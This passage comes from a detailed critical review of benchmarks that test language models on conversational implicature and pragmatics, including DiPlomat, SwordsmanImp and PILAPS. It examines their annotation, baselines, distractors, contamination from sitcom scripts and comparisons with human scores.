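The vaccine excerpt passed every check, but it contains no implicature, because the speaker could not sensibly take the meaning back by adding "but not by much". The rationale only defines the idiom, and a model could learn that definition from a dictionary without any information about who is speaking or why.

The example fits the dataset's instructions, which were to choose turns whose intended meaning differs from the literal one, since technology does not literally leap. Li and colleagues deliberately treat idioms, metaphors and puns as one skill, along with implicature. However, a score on such a mixture is hard to interpret. One commonsense example is a man who wrote "tons of letters", and its rationale explains that the phrase means a very large number, not a weight. A model that interprets this phrase correctly may still fail to work out what the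 passer-by means by mentioning a garage.

In other examples, the speaker is also speaking literally, and the rationale restates what he said. A guest recalls that General James Jones "served very ably" and calls him a very good friend, and the worker concludes that the guest has a high opinion of Jones. Another speaker says that an explosion had about ten times the energy of the first atomic bomb, and the rationale is that the energy was incredibly powerful.

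The dataset does contain real implicatures. A good example is the remark about the child who died in a Border Patrol station. The speaker implies that a hospital would have saved him but never says so, and could have added "though by then it was probably too late" without contradiction. In another excerpt, a speaker discussing unconfirmed reports calls Twitter a good source of information, "but we can't report it until we confirm it". The worker took this as a suggestion not to treat Twitter as a reliable source, which the speaker hints at but never states.

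The example that opens the paper is harder to classify. A former senator jokes that he used to appear on television so often that the host would have said she didn't want to see him anymore. "Well, I doubt that, Senator," she answers. Li and colleagues explain that she could have said "I am not tired of you" but chose a humorous and polite way to put it. The rationale that fits this explanation, that she is being polite and respectful, describes her manner rather than a hidden meaning. "That" refers to the senator's prediction, so her answer, read literally, already tells him that she would not have tired of him.

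Workers' answers varied this much because the form asked them to give a reason for their choice. Some gave the implied meaning, and others explained why the speaker might have put it that way. For one of their experiments, Li and colleagues had to discard these explanations and keep only the implied meanings. They don't report how many of each there were, and a couple of dozen published examples are too few for an estimate.

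### Readers who disagree

Li and colleagues found that workers often disagreed about which turns were pragmatic and what they meant, and sometimes gave opposite interpretations. One published item shows how this can happen. The guest, an opponent of the Turkish president, fears for his life, so he has stayed behind while his team plays in Europe. Asked whether he feels safe in the United States, he mentions hundreds of death threats but says, "I think I feel safe in America." The rationale given in the item is that he is implying he is still not safe.

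That reading is possible, given the threats and the hesitant "I think". But he also says he wouldn't feel safe anywhere else, which suggests he means what he says about America. The check on rationales could not show which reading was correct, because it tested only whether an interpretation was reasonable, and both of these are.

Li and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that two rounds of annotation made the data more objective but removed some of the subjectivity inherent in pragmatic reasoning. Some loss is unavoidable if a test needs gold answers. A rationale that nobody else finds reasonable is more likely to be an error than a valuable minority view, so removing it makes sense. The researchers could still have published the individual responses to show where the workers disagreed.

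In *CEI*, Chun, Sussman and colleagues (2026) asked three trained annotators what emotion a speaker felt in each of 300 short scenarios. Agreement was very low, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.06 and 0.25 depending on the type of remark. They argue that several readings can be valid and that the disagreement is informative, so they released every annotator's label. Low agreement can also mean that the question was too vague, which other researchers can investigate using the released labels.

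DiPlomat's page on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, lists only data prepared for the tasks. It doesn't mention a separate record of what each worker ticked, the confidence scores or the rejected rationales. Users therefore can't tell whether both workers thought the guest felt unsafe or one of them took him at his word.

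## DiPlomat: the tasks, the scores and what they measure

Li and colleagues built three tests from these labels. In the main one, a model finds the pragmatic turns and chooses a rationale for each. In another, it gives one-word answers to questions about an excerpt. In the third, it judges whether a turn entails its rationale. The researchers concluded that 2023 models were poor at pragmatic reasoning, and especially at noticing when it was needed. The scores are weaker evidence for this than they look, because a program that always gave the same answer would have matched or beaten the models on much of the benchmark.

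### Finding a turn and explaining it

The main test has three parts. In the first, the model reads an excerpt and decides whether a given turn is pragmatic. The vaccine excerpt has two turns, so it gives two items. The gold answer is "no" for the interviewer's question and "yes" for the reply about leaps and bounds. The 4,177 excerpts contain 17,129 turns.

In the second part, the model receives the excerpt with a pragmatic turn already marked and picks the rationale for that turn from five options. One is the worker's own, and the other four are distractors.

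The third part combines the first two, so the model gets credit only if it both identifies a turn as pragmatic and picks the right rationale. This part uses only pragmatic turns. The researchers did no new training for it and instead combined the models they had trained for the first two parts.

DiPlomat reports scores for seven small models fine-tuned on about 80% of the data. All seven were first released between 2018 and 2020. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

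| Model | Is the turn pragmatic? | Which rationale fits? | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| BERT | 63.2 | 91.3 | 50.2 |
| RoBERTa-base | 64.4 | 92.0 | 50.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 63.8 | 60.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2 | 64.4 | 90.9 | 13.1 |
| DialoGPT | 65.0 | 24.5 | 3.8 |
| DeBERTa | 64.9 | 92.6 | 43.9 |
| ALBERT | 65.1 | 90.6 | 34.9 |

Li and colleagues' main finding was the gap between the first two columns. The models could explain a pragmatic turn that had been pointed out to them but could not find one themselves. Li and colleagues suspected that the models had memorized patterns that helped them choose a rationale without understanding it. They did not give this test to ChatGPT, by far the most capable system in the study.

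### How well a constant answer does

RoBERTa-large scored 63.8% on the first part, deciding whether a turn is pragmatic or literal, with no variation between runs. It chose the right rationale 60.8% of the time, but scored 0% when it had to do both. If it had recognized even 2% of the 1,062 pragmatic turns in the rationale test, it should have got about a dozen items right on the joint part, so it almost certainly called all of them literal.

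In that case, all its correct answers on the first part were on literal turns, so at least 63.8% of the turns in that test must have been literal. A program that always answered "not pragmatic" would have scored at least that much too. This is an inference from the published scores. Li and colleagues compare their models only with random guessing, which scores 50%.

The best model beats a baseline that always gives the more common label by 1.3 points, or about 27 of the 2,060 turns in the test, and BERT does slightly worse than the baseline. RoBERTa-large scored 61.1% even before any training on DiPlomat. A classifier that has not yet learned what the two labels mean often gives almost every turn the same label, and here that was usually the more common one.

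The overall counts are consistent with this explanation. If each of the 6,494 rationales belongs to a different turn, 62.1% of the 17,129 turns are literal, and the share is a little higher if some turns have two rationales.

The sizes of the test sets are harder to reconcile. According to the paper, the tests for the first two parts contain exactly the same instances. But if all 1,062 pragmatic turns were among the 2,060 turns of the first test, only 48.4% of that test would be literal, and RoBERTa-large could not have scored 63.8% without recognizing some pragmatic turns.

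The files that Li and colleagues released suggest an explanation. Their test set has 668 excerpts, which at 4.1 turns each would make about 2,740 turns, but the paper gives 2,060. Their validation set, which researchers use to choose the best version of a model during training, has 168 excerpts, or about 690 turns, but the paper gives 1,361. Together, the two sets should have about 3,430 turns, close to the paper's total of 3,421, so the researchers probably divided the same excerpts differently for the first part. About 61% of turns in the released test set are literal, so anyone who uses it should compare a model's score with 61%, not 50%.

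The joint part, by contrast, contains only pragmatic turns, so a program that called every turn pragmatic would always pass the first step. If DeBERTa then chose the rationales, the program would score 92.6%, compared with the best published result of 50.2%. A low joint score may therefore mean only that a model often called turns literal, which is reasonable after training on data in which most turns were literal.

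The variation between runs supports the same conclusion. RoBERTa-base's scores varied by about 1.3 points on the first part and 0.4 on the second, but by 11.3 on the joint part. Li and colleagues attribute this to variance accumulating over the two steps, but such small variations could not add up to 11 points. More likely, some runs classified more turns as pragmatic than others did. Those runs would score higher on the pragmatic turns and lower on the literal ones, which would leave the score on the first part almost unchanged.

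The models learned something, since they appear to have flagged a larger share of the pragmatic turns than of the literal ones. Dividing the joint score by the rationale score gives a rough estimate of the share of pragmatic turns a model recognized, assuming that it chose rationales equally well for the turns it recognized and the turns it missed. By this estimate, BERT recognized about 55% of the pragmatic turns. To score 63.2% on the first part, it must also have wrongly flagged about 32% of the literal ones. ALBERT recognized about 39% and wrongly flagged 20%, and GPT-2 recognized 14% and wrongly flagged 7%.

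All three models flagged pragmatic turns more often than literal ones. Accuracy doesn't show this, but F1 averaged over the two labels would have. BERT's average would be about 0.61, compared with 0.39 for the program that always answers "not pragmatic", even though that program has the higher accuracy.

The paper does not report how often the workers agreed, so it is unclear how much better a model could do. If two careful readers would agree on only 70% of turns, a model scoring 65% would be doing well.

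Li and colleagues found that four of the models did about equally well on all five types of reasoning, and inferred that pragmatic reasoning is a single skill. But the models would also do equally well on every type if their scores depended mostly on how readily they called a turn pragmatic. To explain why RoBERTa-large did worse than the smaller RoBERTa-base, the researchers suggest that what a larger model learned before fine-tuning is harder to change, and that pragmatic data is too scarce and varied to change it. A failed training run is a simpler explanation. Large models often fail to learn when fine-tuned on small datasets, and the researchers trained this one with the same learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) as the smaller models.

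### How hard the distractors are

DeBERTa's 92.6% on the second part is far above the chance level of 20%, but how much this means depends on the distractors. For each gold rationale, Li and colleagues picked four very similar rationales written for other turns. They found these with Sentence-Transformers, which converts sentences into lists of numbers that can be compared quickly. They argue that the distractors clearly mean something different once the reader looks at the excerpt.

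This ensures that only one option is correct, but it can make that option easy to find. In the excerpt about temporary workers, the gold rationale includes the phrase "our reliance on temporary workers". A similar rationale from another interview might be about relying on foreign oil. A model could reject it because nobody in the excerpt mentions oil, without working out what the speaker implied.

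Some items are probably harder. The rationale for what the Turkish president's opponent said, "He is implying that he is still not safe", mentions no topic. Elsewhere in the dataset, a man describes hiding in an alcove from a gunman, and the rationale is that he tried to protect himself from danger. If that rationale were a distractor in the opponent's item, the model would have to work out what each man meant.

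The paper's opening illustration shows what a better set of options could look like. In it, a host tells a former senator, "Well, I doubt that, Senator." One wrong option is that the host doubts she would have had him on television. This takes "that" to refer to the wrong part of his remark, and a model that only matched topics could easily choose it. But an option so specific to the conversation is very unlikely to have come from another interview, so the illustration makes the test look harder than the method would normally make it.

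A model might even find the gold rationale without reading the excerpt. If the gold rationale is that the technology has improved by a large margin, the distractors might be about a growing economy, a better treatment, a faster train and a more popular show. The researchers chose each distractor because it resembles the gold rationale, but the distractors need not resemble one another, so the option most like all the rest is a good guess. Testing models with the excerpts hidden would show how well this works, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

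### Questions with one-word answers

The second test has 19,482 questions, three for each rationale. Li and colleagues gave ChatGPT an excerpt and a rationale, and asked it to write a question that began with "What", "Which" or "How" and had a one-word answer. They told it to make the question so hard that it would be "impossible to answer without viewing the statement", meaning the rationale. Crowd workers then supplied the gold answers after receiving the excerpt and several questions, but apparently not the rationale, so they would have had to guess the answer to any question that met this requirement.

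In the published example, two people discuss whether Congress will release the second half of a $700 billion bailout. One thinks it quite possible, now that Barack Obama has asked President Bush to formally request the money. The rationale is that Obama's request may expedite the process. The first question is "What may expedite the process?", and the gold answer is "Request". The second question is which president-elect requested the release of the bailout, and the answer is "Obama".

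Both answers appear in the rationale, so a model that is given the rationale can copy them. The second question doesn't require inferring what the speaker meant, since he names Obama himself. A model that answered "Obama" to the first question would be marked wrong, although the answer is reasonable.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The researchers fine-tuned every model except ChatGPT.

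| Model | Excerpt only | Excerpt and rationale |
|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 20.2 | 29.6 |
| T5-small | 24.9 | 34.1 |
| mT5-small | 19.7 | 29.8 |
| UnifiedQA-base | 28.9 | 38.8 |
| UnifiedQA-large | 32.8 | 42.4 |
| ChatGPT, exact match | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| ChatGPT, gold word anywhere in the answer | 40.6 | 45.1 |

ChatGPT has two scores for the same answers. It often wrote more than the single word that the prompt asked for, so the researchers also calculated a score that counts an answer as correct if the gold word appears anywhere in it. This rule is more generous than the one for the other models, because a long answer has more chances to include the right word. ChatGPT's 40.6% is the highest score without the rationale, but it isn't directly comparable with UnifiedQA-large's 32.8%.

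The fine-tuned models gained between 9 and 10 points when they also had the rationale. Li and colleagues see this as proof that understanding the intended meaning matters. They report an average improvement of 38.47%, a relative figure that counts ChatGPT twice. ChatGPT's rise from 1.0% to 1.5% is included as a 60% improvement, the largest in the average.

Copying answers from the rationale could explain the gain equally well. ChatGPT wrote each question to fit a rationale, so the rationale would often contain the answer even if it only repeated what the speaker had said. A fairer comparison would use only questions whose answers do not appear in the rationale.

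The scores with the rationale are also surprisingly low. Models given this written explanation of the implied meaning still got more than half of the questions wrong. Much of the difficulty must therefore come from something other than working out the implied meaning, perhaps from vague questions or the need to produce the same word as the worker. The paper reports no human score for this test. A second group of workers answering the same questions would have shown how often people choose the same word.

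Li and colleagues consider ChatGPT's result especially disappointing because it wrote the questions and the interviews may have been in its training data. But writing the questions would not have helped it much, because the gold answers came from the workers and ChatGPT had no information about which words they would choose.

### An entailment test with only one right answer

The third test is a natural language inference task, in which the model decides whether a pragmatic turn entails its intended meaning. Such tasks normally have three possible answers: the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. DiPlomat contains only meanings that workers considered correct, so Li and colleagues reduced the choice to "entails" or "not entails", and the gold answer is always "entails".

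The models had no training on DiPlomat for this test. T5-XXL and DeBERTa, which other researchers had fine-tuned on ordinary inference data, scored 45.3% and 44.3%. ChatGPT scored 85.7%, but only 63.8% when prompted to think step by step. The paper gives 50% as the score for random guessing, but the correct answer is "entails" for every item, so a program that always gave that answer would score 100%. A high score may therefore mean only that a model tends to agree.

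The question is also a problem, since an implicature is usually not an entailment. The reporter who said that a sick child died in a Border Patrol station implied that a hospital would have saved him, but the sentence does not entail it. A model that applied the definition of entailment strictly would answer "not entails" and be marked wrong. This might partly explain why ChatGPT did worse when it reasoned step by step, since the extra reasoning could have led it to notice the difference. The paper doesn't include ChatGPT's written reasoning, which would help to settle this.

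Li and colleagues also use this test to argue that context matters, because ChatGPT saw the whole excerpt while the other two models saw only the turn. But ChatGPT was much larger and had different training. To isolate the effect of context, they would have had to test the same model with and without the rest of the excerpt. They released both versions of the data, so other researchers could still run that comparison.

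For one experiment, the researchers kept only the rationales that stated an implied meaning. The released files for that experiment contain 2,551 items, or 39% of DiPlomat's 6,494 rationales. Unless the researchers dropped some for other reasons, most of the rationales do not state an implied meaning in a form that suited this test.

Li and colleagues describe a "huge gap" between ChatGPT and people, but they did not test any people. They assume a human score of 100% because two workers annotated each excerpt, even though their workers often disagreed. When Ruis and colleagues measured human performance on their yes/no test, the average was 86.2%. That was a different task, so the result can't replace the missing score, but it shows that assuming people would get everything right is risky.

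### DiPlomat items in a newer benchmark

A different team has since reused some of DiPlomat's data. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 15 abilities, including pragmatic reasoning. Its pragmatic test has 240 multiple-choice items, 90 from DiPlomat and 150 from *PUB* (Sravanthi, Doshi and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 14 pragmatics tasks with about 28,000 items.

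The team first removed items that seemed ambiguous or had wrong gold answers. They then ran GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-72B, and dropped every item that all three got right. This stops the test from being too easy, but it also keeps the items most likely to have a wrong gold answer. Suppose 10 of 100 items are still mislabelled after the manual check, and all three models get the same 70 of the other 90 right. If at least one model misses each mislabelled item, the filter leaves 30 items, a third of them mislabelled. A better model that answered those 10 items correctly would lose marks on them.

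The risk is greatest for items that ask whether a turn is pragmatic, because those labels were uncertain from the start. The sample DiPlomat item that Li, Xu and colleagues publish is of this kind. An interviewer is discussing a study of teenagers who identify as transgender or gender nonconforming, and asks how far the study reflects teenagers feeling more comfortable with diverse identities and how far it reflects them "sort of experimenting". The model has to decide whether this question uses non-literal language, with "uncertain" as a third option. Sensible readers could easily disagree about whether the interviewer is simply asking for the guest's opinion or hinting that some of the teenagers are only trying out an identity.

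Random guessing on the 240 items would score 30.6%. On most of the abilities, the 18 models on average closed between 22% and 46% of the gap between guessing and a perfect score. The team names only two exceptions, both unrelated to pragmatics, which implies an average pragmatics score between 46% and 63%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model to score above 50% on all the abilities, including pragmatics.

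The paper also combines pragmatic reasoning with three other abilities, such as knowing what different cultures consider polite, into a social awareness score. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with 61.5%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 with 60.0% and Claude Opus 4.1 with 59.5%. GPT-5 Thinking scored 56.5%, GPT-4 scored 46.8%, and the small Qwen3-8B came last with 37.5%. DiPlomat items account for only about 9% of this score, so we can infer very little from it about how well these models would do on DiPlomat itself.

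DeepSeek-V3, which scored 47.0%, was at a disadvantage because it was also one of the three models used to filter the items. The overall scores differ between the main text and the appendix, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 66.1 in one and 61.1 in the other. All 18 models tested date from August 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

The team also tested 36 people, but on only ten of the 240 pragmatic items. The comparison with the models is hard to follow. The paper reports that the median model scored 26.9% higher than the best group of people on social awareness as a whole, but also that it beat people on only one of the 13 abilities compared, which was not a social one. A model that does no better than people on any of the four social abilities should not have a much higher average across them.

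## Sitcom dialogue: SwordsmanImp and PILAPS

Other researchers have taken their dialogues from sitcoms. A scene usually runs for several turns, and the same characters return in every episode, so viewers learn who is vain and who holds a grudge. The lines are full of hints, evasions and irony because misunderstandings are funny. The writers also planned the jokes, so researchers can take punchlines from the script.

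Scripts are also easier to obtain than private conversations. In *GroupChat-Bench*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2024) wanted to test how well models follow group chats over a long period. Workplace chats would have been ideal, but they raise privacy and consent problems, and companies treat them as their own property. The researchers instead used the scripts of *Friends*, *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*.

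Sitcom dialogue is scripted, and a large audience has to get each joke within seconds, so the writers probably make implied meanings easier to catch than friends do in private conversation. A transcript also leaves out the actors' facial expressions and tone of voice, which the writers relied on.

The other risk is that a model's training data already included the lines. According to The A.V. Club's *AI is training itself on Hollywood's subtitles more than its scripts*, journalists at The Atlantic found subtitles from about 53,000 films and 85,000 television episodes in a dataset that Apple, Anthropic, Meta and other companies have used to train models. Jiang and Ferraro (2024), in *Memorization Over Reasoning?*, gave GPT-4o 200 passages from 40 series, films and novels and asked it to name the source. It was right 96% of the time, even when a passage was only 25 words long.

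A model can recognize a scene without understanding it, because scripts rarely explain what their lines imply. Jiang and Ferraro tested how much memory helps by changing the main characters' names. GPT-4o's score fell from 78.2% to 32.0% when it had to guess which character was speaking, but only from 44.3% to 38.6% on questions about what happens in scenes from *Friends*. Memory therefore seems to matter less when the answer is in the dialogue.

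### Choosing the lines for SwordsmanImp

Yue, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Conversational Implicature*, built the SwordsmanImp dataset from *My Own Swordsman*, a Chinese sitcom about people who work at an inn during the Ming dynasty. It has 200 dialogues, which average 6.8 turns and 158 Chinese characters each. Every dialogue contains a target line for the model to interpret.

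Three of the researchers, all with at least two years of training in linguistics, searched the script for lines that deliberately break one of Grice's maxims. They interpreted this criterion broadly. In one of their examples, someone asks whether John is in the office and another person replies, "It's Saturday, you know." They count the reply as a breach of the maxim of relation because it isn't directly connected to the question. Grice would probably have said that the reply, like the remark about the garage, breaks no maxim.

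They then applied the cancellation test, adding a denial of each implied meaning to check that it was an implicature and not an entailment. GRICE's "All of them are there" would have failed the test.

For each target line, the researchers wrote four interpretations: the implied meaning (the correct answer), a literal reading, and two distractors on the same topic as the conversation. These distractors are probably harder to reject than DiPlomat's, which came from unrelated interviews.

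In one dialogue, a young woman called Wei complains that her parents nag her at home and that Xiaoguo is nagging her too, now that she has finally sneaked out. Xiaoguo picks up on the word "sneaked". Wei replies that she meant skating, because the capital is covered in ice and she left on skates. The excuse works in Chinese because the character 溜 can mean either "sneak" or "skate". The gold answer is that Wei has let the truth slip and is trying to cover it up. The literal option is that she skated away from her home in the capital, and one distractor is that she left because she was afraid of the cold.

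The item is a good test of whether a model can recognize a false excuse, but the gold answer is not an implicature in Grice's sense. Wei wants Xiaoguo to believe the story about the skates, so she isn't trying to convey that she made it up. The scriptwriter conveys that to the audience. The cancellation test can't detect this problem, because nothing Wei says entails that she is lying.

The researchers also labelled each line with the maxims it breaks. They counted a maxim as broken if the line broke any of the more detailed rules Grice listed under it, such as "be brief". Wei's excuse is labelled as breaking quality, quantity and manner. Across the dataset, 76 lines break quality, 71 relation, 62 manner and 33 quantity.

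Three doctoral students in linguistics then answered all 200 questions independently, with no time limit, and discussed their wrong answers with the researchers. The researchers removed implicatures that depended on slang or internet jokes, and added other necessary background, such as how two characters are related, in brackets before the dialogue. This check is more thorough than DiPlomat's because the students had to choose between rival interpretations of the same line. The paper does not report how often they chose the gold answer before the discussion, which would have shown how clear the items were.

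A remaining weakness is that the correct answers are the longest on average, at 19.2 characters, compared with 16.4 for the literal readings and about 12 for the distractors. A program that always chose the longest option might therefore score well above the 25% expected by chance. Yue and colleagues do not report that baseline.

### Choosing an answer and explaining it

Ten native speakers averaged 93.1% on a sample of 32 questions. When Yue and colleagues tested the models in late 2023, GPT-4 scored 94.0% on the full set. The next best was CausalLM, an open model with 14 billion parameters, at 78.5%. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 55.0%, and the older text-davinci-002 scored 24.0%, about the same as random guessing.

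GPT-4 had already reached the human score three years ago, which leaves little room for the test to distinguish between current models. In a second experiment, five models wrote their own explanations of the target lines in 32 dialogues, and 15 linguistics students rated them. "Reasonableness" in the table is how closely an explanation matched the interpretation the researchers had written, apparently on a scale up to 5.

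| Model | Choice of option, from probabilities | Choice of option, written out | Reasonableness of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | not tested | 94.0% | 4.24 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | not tested | 55.0% | 3.17 |
| Chinese-Alpaca-2 | 41.5% | 42.0% | 2.34 |
| CausalLM | 78.5% | 31.5% | 2.33 |
| OpenBuddy-Llama2 | 42.5% | 21.5% | 2.11 |

CausalLM was far better than GPT-3.5-Turbo at choosing an option but worse at explaining a line. Yue and colleagues conclude that a model can be good at multiple choice without being able to explain an implicature, and that multiple-choice tests are not enough.

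The way the researchers collected answers may explain much of this mismatch. For the open models, they took whichever of the letters A, B, C and D had the highest probability. The GPT models had to write an answer, which the researchers then read. When CausalLM also had to write its answer, it gave no definite choice more than half the time, and its score dropped to 31.5%. The five models rank in the same order by their scores on written answers as by the ratings of their explanations. Five models are too few to prove much, but CausalLM's main difficulty may have been writing any usable answer.

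The models' explanations varied less in fluency than in accuracy, so a fluent explanation could still be quite wrong. All five models scored above 4 for fluency, although CausalLM often switched to English. GPT-4 scored 4.65 for logic, while the three open models scored about 3.5.

In one scene, Shitou, who is drunk, calls for more wine. His sister Xiangyu tells him to finish the whole jug, and when he protests that it holds forty-four ounces, she asks whether he can't drink a thousand ounces in one gulp. In OpenBuddy-Llama2's explanation, she had come to accept his drinking. In GPT-4's, she was being sarcastic, doubted that he could finish the jug, and was fed up with him. Yue and colleagues object that she is being ironic, not questioning how much he can drink, and give the implied meaning as "he cannot drink any more", which differs only slightly from GPT-4's reading. Comparing every explanation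 with a single reference makes the ratings more consistent, but a model can lose marks for a sensible reading that the researchers did not write down.

Yue and colleagues also found that no maxim was consistently harder than the others, for models or for people. They suggest that many dialogues break several maxims at once, which would hide any difference, but the small size of the groups is a better explanation. Only 33 lines break the maxim of quantity, so each answer moves that score by 3 points. The totals for the four maxims add up to 242, so if every dialogue has at least one label, at most 42 of the 200 can have more than one.

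### The two larger tests in PILAPS

The newest Chinese sitcom items, in PILAPS, also come from *My Own Swordsman*. Besides the brief yes/no set, Cao and colleagues included a set of constructed items and an "extended" set of sitcom dialogue, both in English and Chinese.

The constructed set has 165 items in each language. The English ones come from PragMega, a collection written by cognitive scientists. Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022) had used these materials in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* to study which mistakes models make. Most items have a short story, a remark by one of the characters, and a question about what the character meant. In one, Lenny asks his date Bianka where she lives, and she says, "I live on the moon." The gold answer is that she doesn't want him to know her address.

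Each wrong option has a label that identifies a particular kind of mistake. Cao and colleagues sort the labels into four groups:

- Literal: the option takes the words at face value. Bianka is an alien.
- Wrong pragmatic: the option goes beyond the words but reaches the wrong meaning. Bianka is not educated.
- Associative: the option picks up something in the story without working out the point. Bianka is trying to make Lenny angry.
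- Non-sequitur: the option has nothing to do with what the speaker meant. In an item where a friend tells the winner of a race that he is slow, one option is that he needs a new computer.

Some of these categories are hard to tell apart. An attempt to make Lenny angry would be a hidden intention, so that option could equally well be classed with the wrong pragmatic ones.

For the Chinese constructed set, three language models each wrote a version of every item, replacing names, places and idioms where necessary. Annotators scored the versions and corrected the best one for each item. They left out five jokes whose puns do not work in Chinese.

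The extended set has 60 items in each language, 20 each for humour, irony and broken maxims. Hu and colleagues had found these three the most difficult for earlier models. The English dialogue comes from *The Big Bang Theory* and the Chinese dialogue from *My Own Swordsman*. Cao and colleagues chose the scenes separately for each language, so the two sets are not translations. They wrote the answer options, except for the correct answers in the humour items, which are the original punchlines.

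In one English item, Mark tells Tom he is ready to go home. Tom says he has only just arrived, and Mark answers, "Good, perfect timing." Mark means that Tom can drive him home straight away. The literal option is that Mark is pleased by the coincidence.

Cao and colleagues tried to make the scenes harder to recognize by changing the characters' names and condensing several scenes into a short scenario, but this probably helps only partly. In Jiang and Ferraro's experiment, GPT-4o still identified the source of 26% of 25-word passages with changed names, and 48% of 50-word ones. Kim and colleagues also renamed the characters in *The Big Bang Theory*, then asked three models questions about the series without showing them any dialogue. The models scored between 22.5% and 29.6%, where random guessing would score 20%. Their scores may reflect some memory of the plot, or just good guesses based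 on the answer options.

Recognising the scene helps a model most on the humour items, because if it remembers the scene, it also remembers the correct answer. On the irony and maxims items, it would have to remember an explanation of the line.

### How models compare with people

Ten native speakers of each language answered the extended items. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The models answered directly, without first writing out their reasoning.

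| | Humour, English | Irony, English | Maxims, English | Humour, Chinese | Irony, Chinese | Maxims, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 66.0 | 85.0 | 79.0 | 66.5 | 90.0 | 91.0 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 78.3 | 95.0 | 86.7 | 85.0 | 95.0 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61.7 | 85.0 | 65.0 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 88.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.7 | 41.7 | 85.0 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 26.7 | 48.3 | 46.7 | 10.0 | 35.0 | 23.3 |
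| Average of all eight models | 41.7 | 54.4 | 52.7 | 42.3 | 52.3 | 49.0 |
| Random guessing | 20 | 25 | 25 | 20 | 25 | 25 |

Cao and colleagues emphasize that most models fall short of native speakers. Six of the eight they tested trailed people in all six columns, but those models all date from 2024 or 2025. Gemini-3.5-Flash did better than people in five columns and was only a point behind in the sixth. DeepSeek-V4-Flash beat people on Chinese humour and matched them on English irony. The average therefore reflects the choice of models more than the ability of the best ones.

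As on the brief set, Cao and colleagues ran the Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen3 models with little or no built-in reasoning so that it would not interfere with their comparison of prompts.

Gemini's lead is largest on humour, at 12 points in English and 18.5 in Chinese, but it is also hardest to interpret there. In one English item, Jake has just broken up with his girlfriend. Daniel tells him to look on the bright side, and Jake asks what that is. The gold answer is "Only nine more months to Comic-Con", a convention for fans of comics and science fiction. Another option is "I once spilled my drink all over a date." Someone who chooses that line may simply find it funnier. A model trained on the episode's dialogue may recognize the Comic-Con line without understanding the joke.

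Training on the scripts can't be enough for a model to pick the right punchline, since several models scored close to chance on humour. Llama-3.3-70B chose the right Chinese punchline only 10% of the time, half the chance level, so it must have chosen some of the wrong endings more often than chance. Cao and colleagues don't report running the humour items without the dialogue, which would show how often a model can pick the original punchline from the list alone.

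On irony and maxims, Gemini's results range from 10 points ahead of people to 1 point behind. Each column is based on only 20 items, so one item is worth 5 points. These differences are too small to show that Gemini is better than people, but they don't suggest that it is worse.

### Why the sitcom items are harder

The models did much better on the constructed items than on the sitcom items. On the three phenomena that the two sets share, their average fell from about 65% to 50% in English and from about 61% to 48% in Chinese. Every model did worse on the sitcom items in both languages. Even Gemini dropped, from 98.6% to 86.7% in English and from 95.9% to 90.0% in Chinese.

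Cao and colleagues suggest that models have trouble combining information from several turns and picking up implicit social cues. The results don't isolate either cause, because the two sets contain entirely different items. The difference in length may also be small. The three extended examples in the paper have three or four lines of dialogue each, about as much text as a constructed item.

A more obvious difference is that the constructed items have a narrator. In the item about the race, the reader learns that John finished way ahead of the others and that his friend laughed before calling him slow, so the remark only makes sense as irony. In a sitcom item about a stiff neck, Alex suggests a massage, and Ben says that he relishes "the thought of a stranger covering my body with oil". No narrator describes his voice or face, so the reader has to notice that the wording makes a massage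 sound unpleasant.

A regular viewer would also know how the speaker feels about being touched. Renaming the characters keeps viewers from using that knowledge, which is one of the main reasons to use a sitcom. The Comic-Con joke also depends on knowing that the characters are devoted fans. Jiang and Ferraro tested three people on 100 multiple-choice questions before and after renaming the characters. The score of the one who knew the series fell by 7.2 points, while the other two scores changed by less than 3. One viewer is very little evidence, but the result suggests that familiar names help people as well as models.

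The wrong options may also differ in difficulty. PragMega includes options as implausible as the new computer, while Cao and colleagues wrote their own options for irony and maxims in the sitcom set. If theirs are more tempting, scores would be lower even if the dialogues were equally clear.

Models may also have an advantage on the constructed items because Hu and colleagues put their materials online in 2022, so the English questions and their answers could have been in the training data. But this can't be the main reason scores fall, since the Chinese versions are new and scores fall by nearly as much in Chinese.

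Cao and colleagues argue that the sitcom items are not simply harder for everyone, because people do better on them than most models. But the study tested people only on these items, where they averaged 76.7% in English. If people would score 95% on the constructed items, their drop would be larger than the models' drop. A stronger design would give people and models the same target lines and vary only how much of the scene comes with them.

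### Literal readings and other mistakes

When models chose a wrong answer, it was most often the literal one. Across the six phenomena whose wrong options are labelled, literal options account for 79% of errors on the English constructed items and 66% on the Chinese ones. For irony in English, the share is 94%. A typical mistake would be to conclude that John, who has just won his race, is not a good runner.

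The models' mistakes are more varied on sitcom dialogue. In the English irony items, literal options fall to 54% of their mistakes, and associative options rise from 6% to 42%. For example, an associative option for Ben's remark about massage is that he considers massage therapy an underrated profession. More than half of people's mistakes on these items were also associative, which fits the idea that the wrong options in this set are more tempting.

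People made fewer literal mistakes than models for all three phenomena and in both languages. The table shows the share of wrong answers that were literal.

| | Models, English | People, English | Models, Chinese | People, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 37.5% | 20.6% | 29.6% | 11.9% |
| Irony | 54.3% | 44.8% | 75.6% | 15.0% |
| Maxims | 65.2% | 59.5% | 35.9% | 16.7% |

The direction is consistent, but some of the human figures are based on very few mistakes. Ten people answered 20 Chinese irony items and got 90% right, so they made 20 mistakes in total, 3 of them literal. The English differences for irony and maxims are modest, and people differ from the average model there mainly by making fewer mistakes of every kind.

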